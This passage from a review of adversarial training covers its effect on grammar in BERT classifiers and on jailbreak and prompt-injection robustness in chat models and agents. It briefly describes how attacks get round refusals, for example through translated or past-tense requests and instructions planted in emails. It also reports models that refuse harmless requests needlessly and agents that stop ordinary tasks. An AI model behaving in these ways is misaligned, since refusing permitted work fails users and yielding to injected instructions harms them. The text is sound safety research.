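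Work on multilingual models also gives cause for doubt. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) sorts neurons by whether they are associated with normal text, shuffled text, or both. The groups were about equally informative about the grammatical features of languages. These features describe whole languages rather than single sentences, so the finding is only indirect evidence about BERT classifiers.

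### Error rates on five datasets

Most studies that compare tasks measure accuracy, not grammar. Miyato and colleagues trained recurrent networks on five datasets, and Sato and colleagues later reimplemented the method. Both groups also tried virtual adversarial training, which penalises any change in the predicted probabilities under the worst perturbation. Since this penalty doesn't use the correct label, the network can also train on unlabelled text.

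Each cell gives the error rates for ordinary, adversarial and virtual adversarial training, in that order. Elec contains Amazon reviews of electronic products, and Rotten Tomatoes contains the film-review snippets that other studies call MR.

| Dataset | Task | Miyato and colleagues | Sato and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment | 7.39% / 6.21% / 5.91% | 7.05% / 6.12% / 5.69% |
| Elec | Sentiment | 6.24% / 5.61% / 5.54% | 6.24% / 5.94% / 5.66% |
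| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment | 17.9% / 16.8% / 19.1% | 17.36% / 15.84% / 14.26% |
| RCV1 | Topic | 7.40% / 7.12% / 7.05% | 12.01% / 10.93% / 11.80% |
| DBpedia | Ontology class | 0.90% / 0.79% / 0.76% | 0.94% / 0.92% / 0.91% |

Adversarial training with labels reduced the error in all ten comparisons. The error rose only with virtual adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes, in the experiments of Miyato and colleagues. They suggest that this dataset has too few labelled sentences and that the sentences are too short. Each training step used 64 labelled snippets and 512 unlabelled texts from a pool of almost eight million Amazon reviews. A network could satisfy the penalty on the unlabelled texts perfectly by giving every text the same probabilities. Miyato and colleagues think this penalty overwhelmed the ordinary loss, making the network's predictions more stable but less accurate.

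In their reimplementation, Sato and colleagues used the same snippets and the same source of unlabelled reviews, but virtual adversarial training cut their error by 3.1 points, so the dataset alone probably doesn't explain the poor result that Miyato and colleagues got. One difference is that Sato and colleagues used results on held-out data to decide when to stop training, whereas Miyato and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps. Stopping early could have kept the penalty from dominating training, though neither study tested this.

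The size of the benefit on each task also varied between the two studies. Adversarial training removed 12% of the original error on DBpedia and 4% on RCV1 in the first study, but 2% and 9% in the second. The second study's improvement on DBpedia amounts to 14 fewer errors on 70,000 test articles. Sato and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for large-scale pretraining on RCV1 and DBpedia, which made their baselines weaker. Their baseline error on RCV1 was 12.01%, compared with 7.40% in the first study, so part of the larger gain may have come from making up for poor pretraining. IMDB had the largest reduction in both studies, at 16% and 13%.

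The same training method can also improve accuracy on one task and robustness on another. *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) trained classifiers on automatically transformed texts, without searching for the most damaging changes. The topic classifiers became more resistant to attack, while the sentiment classifiers became about 5% more accurate on average but no more resistant.

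### "Good" and "bad" move apart

Miyato and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the embedding of "bad" away from that of "good" in their IMDB networks, although the two words share a grammatical role. The cosine distance between them rose from 0.361 to 0.463, and "good" fell from fourth to 36th among the nearest neighbours of "bad". Random noise raised the distance only to 0.377.

After adversarial training, "bad" was no longer among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", which were all adjectives: "decent", "great", "nice", "fine", "entertaining", "interesting", "Good", "excellent", "solid" and "cool". The neighbours of "bad" were also all adjectives, including "terrible", "poor" and "laughable". The embeddings had come to separate favourable adjectives from unfavourable ones, and nothing in these lists suggests that they became worse at the grammatical task of separating adjectives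 from other words. The lists cover only ten neighbours of each of two words, which is a very small sample.

Separating "good" from "bad" in the embeddings doesn't require adversarial training either. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, began with embeddings in which "bad" was the ninth-nearest neighbour of "good". Ordinary training on IMDB pushed it out of the top ten. When they combined adversarial training with other methods, the neighbours included "well-acted", "thought-provoking" and one verb, "recommend". The original ten were less uniform and included "really", "but" and "movie".

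Training on part-of-speech labels makes words of the same grammatical class more similar, and adversarial training adds slightly to this effect. Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017), in *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, measured the average cosine similarity between words with the same part of speech. For English it was 0.359 before training, 0.422 after ordinary training and 0.424 after adversarial training. For French the figures were 0.299, 0.373 and 0.379. A stronger perturbation raised the English figure to 0.436, but an even stronger one gave 0.429.

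Sato and colleagues found a larger effect on marking the incorrect words in essays by learners of English, a task that requires grammar. The task's score combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. Adversarial training raised it from 39.21 to 42.28, while random noise raised it only to 39.90.

Adversarial training thus seems to strengthen whatever distinction the labels mark, whether sentiment or part of speech. That doesn't explain why it preserved subject-verb agreement in BERT classifiers whose labels were unrelated to agreement. The two findings also concern different parts of a network. The first concerns input embeddings, which are the same wherever a word occurs, while the minimal-pair tests use the vectors that BERT computes for a particular sentence. Training on sentiment could change the embeddings while the layers above them still encoded agreement.

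### How much grammar was left to save

The four BERT datasets differ mainly in how ordinary fine-tuning affected the model. The first two rows of the table below show average losses across the eight minimal-pair tests, relative to pretrained BERT. Text lengths for AG News and DBpedia come from Sachan and colleagues.

| | MR | AG News | SUBJ | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points of grammar lost, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
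| Points of grammar lost, adversarial training | 1.6 | −0.5 (a gain) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Accuracy of the ordinary classifier | 87.1% | 94.3% | 96.8% | 99.4% |
| Classes | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Texts in the training data | About 10,000 | 120,000 | About 10,000 | 560,000 |
| Average text length | 20 words | 46 words | One sentence | 56 words |

After adversarial training, all four models scored within two points of pretrained BERT on average. After ordinary fine-tuning, they scored between 0.9 points (DBpedia) and 9.3 points (MR) below it, so adversarial training had very little damage to prevent on DBpedia. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered parsing scores the most on MR and the least on DBpedia.

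This pattern arises partly because the damage and the adversarial model's lead both depend on the ordinary model's score, so an unusually bad run of the ordinary model would increase both. Chance could easily change the order of AG News and SUBJ.

The amount of damage may not fully explain how much adversarial training recovers, either. With island effects and the tuning collection's anaphora test excluded, ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 1.7 points on AG News and 1.4 on DBpedia. Adversarial training recovered 1.6 points on AG News but only 0.2 on DBpedia. The clearest case is argument structure, where the ordinary and adversarial DBpedia models both lost 4.0 points. However, a difference of about a point between two datasets could be due to chance.

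A ceiling effect explains some of the DBpedia results. The ordinary DBpedia model already scored 98.22% on BLiMP's anaphora test, above pretrained BERT's 97.15%, so there was little room for improvement. The ceiling doesn't apply to argument structure, where the ordinary model scored 77.60%.

### Why film reviews did more damage than Wikipedia articles

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the lost grammar to a few words that dominate the representation of a sentence. Film reviews fit this account well, since Pham and colleagues estimate that a single word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 sentences. They took the sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five shuffled versions, about 65% of the development set, and found the word that contributed most to each prediction. When a sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive,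 and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative 94.4% of the time. But the dictionary contained only about 57% of these words, so the direct evidence covers a little over a third of the development set.

DBpedia is a counterexample to the simple account that grammar suffers wherever words alone are enough to give the label. A linear classifier that only counts words labels 96.4% of DBpedia articles correctly, according to figures that Miyato and colleagues cite. BERT's ordinary accuracy on shuffled text was also high, at 94.57% on DBpedia and 90.24% on AG News. Yet ordinary fine-tuning damaged anaphora agreement badly on AG News and hardly at all on DBpedia. Grammatical damage was greatest on MR, even though shuffling also reduced accuracy most there.

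The account could still hold if the important factor is how few words the classifier needs. A Wikipedia abstract may contain a dozen words that each indicate an athlete or a village, so no single word has to determine the classification. The influence trees of Ebrahimi and colleagues can't resolve this question, because ordinary fine-tuning gave flatter trees on DBpedia too. Nobody has repeated the single-word analysis of Pham and colleagues on all four datasets.

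Task difficulty matches the damage better. Average damage falls as classification accuracy rises, from MR, with the lowest accuracy and most damage, to DBpedia, with the highest accuracy and least damage. Easy tasks might damage BERT less because the loss soon becomes small, which makes the updates small too. But four datasets would fall into a predicted order by chance one time in 24, and AG News and SUBJ swap places in the damage ranking if the tuning collection's anaphora test is left out. The model also saw each MR review about 20 times, which was probably enough to bring the loss on those reviews close to zero too, and that would weaken the explanation.

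The number of classes might also matter. A classifier with two labels can reduce a text to a single number, whereas one with 14 has to keep more distinctions, some of which might help to preserve grammar. But the number of classes can't explain why ordinary fine-tuning did more than twice as much damage on MR as on SUBJ, because both have two. Dataset size can't explain that difference either, nor can text length, since both datasets consist of short texts.

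DBpedia has the most classes, the most training texts, the longest texts on average and the highest accuracy, and its model was trained on only a third of the data, in a single pass. Any of these properties could explain why DBpedia is the exception. No second dataset shares some of them but not others, so the results can't show which one protected the model's grammar.

### Training-set size within one task

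Studies of accuracy have varied the amount of data more directly. Yasunaga and colleagues found that adversarial training improved part-of-speech labelling by 0.35 points in languages with little training data and by 0.20 points in languages with more. They attribute the larger gain to adversarial training preventing overfitting. But the languages with little data also had more errors to correct. Adversarial training removed 4.0% of the errors in those languages and 5.6% in the others, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having little data from the effect of a low starting score.

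Keeping the task fixed avoids part of this problem. *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) added adversarially altered texts to AG News and trained a BERT classifier and a convolutional network. With all the training data, accuracy fell by 0.2 points for one classifier and 0.5 for the other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found a similarly small loss on this dataset with embedding perturbations. With a random tenth of the data, the BERT classifier's accuracy did not fall, and the convolutional network's rose by 2.0 points. The effect on accuracy therefore changed with the amount of data, even though the topics and the kind of text stayed the same. A similar experiment on DBpedia, using minimal pairs as the measure and several runs at each data size, would show whether the model kept its grammatical competence because it saw so many different articles so few times.

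## Adversarial training of large generative models

BERT classifiers only choose a label, but developers now also apply adversarial training to models that write text. They train a chat model to refuse harmful requests however an attacker words them. They train an agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools, to ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails or web pages it reads. Researchers also measure the side effects on other abilities differently, by counting refusals of harmless requests, completed tasks or correct exam answers, and they rarely test grammar.

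A worse score on such a measure can mean that the model has lost an ability, or that it still has the ability but now declines to use it. A film-review classifier can't decline to answer, so the classifier studies can't show whether adversarial training changes how often a model declines.

### Continuous adversarial training

R2D2 was the first method to make chat models clearly more robust. It trained them on misleading strings of text, each of which took 2,565 forward passes to find. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) introduced continuous adversarial training (CAT) for chat models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. CAT replaces that search with ten gradient steps on the word embeddings.

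Each example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that." The perturbation δ is chosen to make the harmful reply as likely as possible. The model then trains to minimise

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalises the harmful reply. The third, the utility term, rewards ordinary answers y_u to ordinary requests x_u. R2D2 had needed such a term to stop the model from refusing everything.

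The utility term also gives reason to expect less damage to grammar than in classifiers, because it trains the model to predict the next word of normal text, which is how the model learned grammar. In this respect CAT is closer to ALUM, which perturbed embeddings during pretraining, than to fine-tuning on film reviews.

A second version, CAPO, uses no ordinary chat data. It aims to raise the log-odds of refusal over the harmful reply by 1/(2β) relative to the original model, where β is a set parameter. With β = 0.25, this means multiplying the odds by e² ≈ 7.4. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, so training pushes the model less towards refusing everything.

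Xhonneux and colleagues set ε as a fraction of the average length of a word embedding, between 0.05 and 0.1 in most experiments, and applied it to each word piece separately. They also trained seven versions of a 2-billion-parameter model, varying ε from 0.00125 to 0.3 along with β. Larger values of ε made the model more robust but lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The model at one extreme was robust but useless, while the model at the other scored slightly higher on MMLU than the original and was less robust. As with classifiers, the loss in performance depends on the strength of training.

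### "Tell me a story"

Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Similarly, it refused a command to give bomb-making instructions but answered when the request was phrased as a polite question. They attribute this to the training data, in which harmful requests are mostly commands.

The model had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their grammatical form. This isn't a loss of grammar, because to treat commands and questions differently, the model has to tell them apart, if only by their first words. The failure resembles that of classifiers that give the same answer after an antonym reverses a text's meaning. In both cases, the model responds to what two texts share and misses the difference that matters.

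MMLU, as usually run, doesn't detect a model's refusals of harmless requests. Researchers normally leave out the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and a model may refuse far more often with it. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful training data and counted the refusals by hand.

Later work traces needless refusals to similar causes. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes them to the model learning to associate refusal with harmless wording in harmful training prompts. Training on a general set of harmless instructions still left many needless refusals, while training on harmless requests with the same wording gave a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *CHASE* (2026), which trains a model against an automated attacker, reports that the model's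 refusals of harmless prompts vary with the type of prompt and aren't random. If so, better training data might prevent many needless refusals.

### Distributional adversarial training

Robust chat models often still answer a harmful request if someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this happens because the training requests are too few and too similar. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), starts from harmful replies. For each reply, a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, writes 1,000 requests that might have led to it. The researchers keep the 16 requests per reply that work best on the model they want to defend, 1,600 in all, and then run CAT on them.

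DAT and the baseline both make three changes to CAT. First, they replace the utility term with a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary chat data. Second, they remove the cut-offs that kept CAT from pushing its first two terms too far. Third, they put no effective limit on the perturbation's length, so only the number and size of the steps restrict it, as in FreeLB++.

The table shows the share of harmful behaviours that at least one of five attacks could elicit. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that look unsafe, such as asking how to kill a computer process. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult science questions.

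| Model | Training | Attack success | XSTest compliance | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Generated requests only | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CAT | 93% | 54.4% | 78.7% | 60.7% |
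| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 18% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 58.4% |

On Llama-3-8B, DAT improved robustness far more than CAT did, with the same loss of compliance. Both methods lowered the XSTest score by almost 20 points but barely changed the MMLU score, so the training seems to have made the model refuse more often rather than reduced its knowledge. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT also lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 3.5 points, which suggests some loss of ability. DAT used 40 attack steps on that model, twice as many as CAT, so stronger perturbations may explain the extra loss.

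When Hu and colleagues trained on the generated requests without perturbing the embeddings (the row for generated requests), compliance fell by 12.4 points. Adding the perturbations lowered it by another 7.2 points, so most of the loss in DAT appears even without them.

The researchers also varied the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps to plot robustness against XSTest compliance for Llama-3-8B. DAT was more robust than the other adversarial methods across the range of compliance. When they tuned it to comply almost as often as the undefended model, it was still about as robust as the older methods. Greater robustness doesn't always require more refusals. In another experiment, raising the number of generated requests per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed at about 40%.

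### An analysis based on in-context learning

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks made of words. They study a simplified transformer that receives N solved examples of a linear regression problem in its prompt and must solve one more. An attacker may change the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with budget ε on the embeddings, the model's error under attack satisfies

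$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values σ_i of the embedding matrix describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. If σ_min is 1 and the embedding matrix stays the same, raising ε from 0 to 1 halves the first term. So a larger budget for embeddings can lower the limit on the damage from changes to the input.

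The bound doesn't show that the model stays useful. If the embeddings are fixed, the predictions in Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model shrink towards zero as ε grows. The constant term in the bound is large enough to allow for a model that always predicts zero. An attack can't change that model's output, but the model is as useless as a chat model that refuses every request.

The formula also suggests that very large and very small singular values make a model less robust. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT and tested the result on six chat models. They measured usefulness by having a language model compare each chat model's answers to ordinary requests with an older OpenAI model's answers, correcting for length. A win rate of 50% means the two models' answers were judged equally good.

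| Model | Original | CAT | CAT with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.86% | 36.66% | 65.13% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.96% | 15.76% | 29.09% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.70% | 67.51% | 65.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.99% | 45.71% | 29.74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.14% | 77.07% | 74.06% |
| Gemma-2B | 63.96% | 41.75% | 40.37% |

CAT lowered the win rate of every model, by 14 to 75 points. The penalty raised the win rate considerably for Vicuna and Mistral but reduced it for the other four. Fu and Wang still see a better overall balance between robustness and usefulness, because Llama-2 and Qwen became more robust with only a small loss of usefulness. That argument doesn't apply to Llama-3.1-8B, which lost another 16 points and became more vulnerable to one attack and only slightly more resistant to two others.

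It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the gains. The adversarial loss had a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in the new method, and a smaller weight could by itself make a model more useful. Another reason for doubt is that varying the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect.

Win rates also can't show whether a model has become less able to answer well or less willing to answer, because a needless refusal would normally lose the comparison, as would a wrong or badly written answer.

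### WARDEN and the weight of hard examples

CAT gives every harmful request equal weight, although a few may be much harder to defend against than the rest. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give the harder ones more weight. Their method, WARDEN, can be added to CAT, CAPO and similar methods. If L_i is the adversarial loss on example i, its weight in a batch is

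$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. The harder one gets 52% of the weight with τ = 20, 73% with τ = 2, and 98% with τ = 0.5. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model or recomputes the best value at every step.

The table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack and the number of harmless requests answered, using the 40 requests from Xhonneux and colleagues.

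| Model and base method | WARDEN | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | No | 22.62% | 39 of 40 | 58.24% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | τ recomputed | 12.13% | 19 of 40 | 56.53% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | No | 44.12% | 39 of 40 | 51.46% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | τ recomputed | 20.63% | 38 of 40 | 52.38% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | No | 6.25% | 40 of 40 | 64.18% |
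| Llama-3-8B, CAT | τ learned | 0% | 26 of 40 | 63.58% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | τ recomputed | 4.50% | 40 of 40 | 64.00% |

On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN roughly halved the attack success rate, but the model answered only half as many harmless requests as before. Its MMLU score fell by less than two points, so that score reflected little of the damage. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced attack success by a similar amount, and the model answered just one fewer harmless request.

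With only 40 requests, small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama-3-8B trained with CAT. The publicly released version answered 34 requests, and the one they trained themselves answered all 40. Chance differences of that size could explain many of the results in this area, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 39 to 19.

### Agents that have to finish the task

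A chat model can refuse a harmful request, but an agent that stops whenever it sees a suspicious email fails its user. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents complete harmless tasks after training against planted instructions.

They compare two ways of training. In supervised training, the agent sees text containing a planted instruction and learns to copy the actions that the original model took when the text was clean. In reinforcement learning, it tries the task itself and receives a reward only if it completes the user's task without following the planted instruction. Both methods also include clean tasks. The planted instructions came from three automated attackers, two from earlier work and one that He and colleagues designed to find more varied attacks.

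The table shows the share of 97 clean tasks that each agent completed. The tasks come from a different benchmark than the training tasks.

| Model | Attacker used for training data | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 61.86% | 54.64% | 49.48% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 61.86% | 60.82% | 53.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE's own | 61.86% | 59.79% | 58.76% |
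| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 40.21% | 29.90% | 15.46% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 40.21% | 25.77% | 16.49% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE's own | 40.21% | 35.05% | 29.90% |

Every defended agent completed fewer tasks than the original, and supervised training always caused a bigger drop. Llama-8B had the worst drop, from 39 completed tasks to 15 after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks. Qwen3-4B's smallest drop was one task, which could easily be chance.

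After supervised training on the more varied attacks, Llama-8B completed 29 tasks, nearly twice as many as with either older dataset, and resisted unseen attacks better. As with DAT, broader coverage of attacks improved robustness without further loss of capability.

He and colleagues suggest that supervised training may teach agents to refuse or stop whenever harmless text contains a command, the cue that misled the R2D2 model. They also point out that, under the simple reward, an agent that ignores the planted instruction but stops too early gets zero, the same as one that obeys it, and so learns little about which mistake it made.

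Their own training method gives feedback on individual word pieces. It compares how likely the agent's output would be if the agent were told to ignore the planted instruction with how likely it would be if the agent were told to obey. It also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 63 tasks, up from 60 before training, and Llama-8B completed 40, up from 39. These gains are too small to show that the agents improved, but the losses had disappeared. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 92.78% of its tasks, compared with 93.81% before training.

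Completion rates alone don't show why the other agents failed, because an agent that can no longer use a tool and one that mistakes an ordinary email for an attack both leave the task unfinished. Counting how many failures ended in a refusal or an early stop would help separate these two causes.

### Separating lost ability from needless refusal

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC are useful for detecting lost ability because refusals usually don't affect their scores. On ARC, for example, researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers, so it cannot decline. If these scores hold steady while the model refuses more harmless requests, the main change is probably in its willingness to answer.

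Tests of willingness need harmless requests that could plausibly trigger a refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports two defences, neither based on adversarial training, under which a model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. But on XSTest, which contains such requests, they raised its refusal rate by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points. Researchers usually detect refusals by searching for typical phrases. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a classifier for harmful content can't replace this search, because it would correctly label a needless refusal as safe.

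Whether a defence appears to make a model refuse more harmless requests can depend on the test. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the vectors inside the network as well as the embeddings. Their Llama-3-8B models complied with 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones, compared with 100% for the original. When Hu and colleagues tested the released model on XSTest, it complied with 44.4%, compared with 66.0% for the original. This was one of the largest drops among the defences tested.

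As with grammar in classifiers, the choice of comparison model matters. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues included a model trained without perturbations to refuse harmful requests. It complied with 93.6% of harmless requests, while the adversarially trained models complied with 93.8% to 96.2% and the original with 97.6%. The differences among the trained models are within the margin of error, and there is no evidence here that the perturbations caused the refusals. On Llama-3-8B, by contrast, ordinary refusal training left MMLU at 63.9%, and adversarial training lowered it to 61.3%.

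Needless refusal isn't a reliable sign of robustness either. Across 21 language models, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The 21 models differ in many other ways, so the result doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training on any one of them.

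### The missing grammar test

No published study appears to report minimal-pair scores for an adversarially trained generative model. The test would be easy to run. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher total probability than the ungrammatical one, and it can't refuse because it doesn't generate any text. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on BLiMP, a minimal-pair benchmark, of 81.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, 83.3% for Mistral 7B and 82.5% for Qwen3 8B.

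Minimal pairs also suit generative models better than they suit BERT classifiers, because a generative model keeps using its word-prediction layer throughout adversarial training.

Stable knowledge scores don't show that a model has kept its grammar. Kong and colleagues disabled part of the activity of about 1% of the neurons in certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on a second collection of minimal pairs, which concentrates on agreement and similar dependencies, fell from 84.4% to 55.2%, little better than guessing, while accuracy on the easier ARC questions fell only from 81.1% to 76.2%. When they did the same to a different 40% of the neurons, the grammar score rose slightly to 85.9% and the ARC score fell to 60.4%. A model can therefore lose much of its grammar while keeping most of its knowledge, or the reverse. These were deliberate interventions, so they don't show that adversarial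 training harms grammar.

The same experiment suggests that BLiMP's average can be misleading. The intervention that cut accuracy on the second collection nearly to chance lowered the BLiMP score by only 3.7 points, to 77.5%. Warstadt and colleagues found that earlier models were reliable on agreement but did poorly on subtler rules, such as where a sentence allows the word "ever", so an average can combine areas of grammar that a model handles well with areas it never learned.

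A useful comparison would score three models separately on each area of grammar: the original model, one trained to refuse without perturbations, and one trained adversarially on the same requests. The released models that Hu and colleagues tested would be a convenient place to start, since their robustness, XSTest compliance and MMLU scores are already known.
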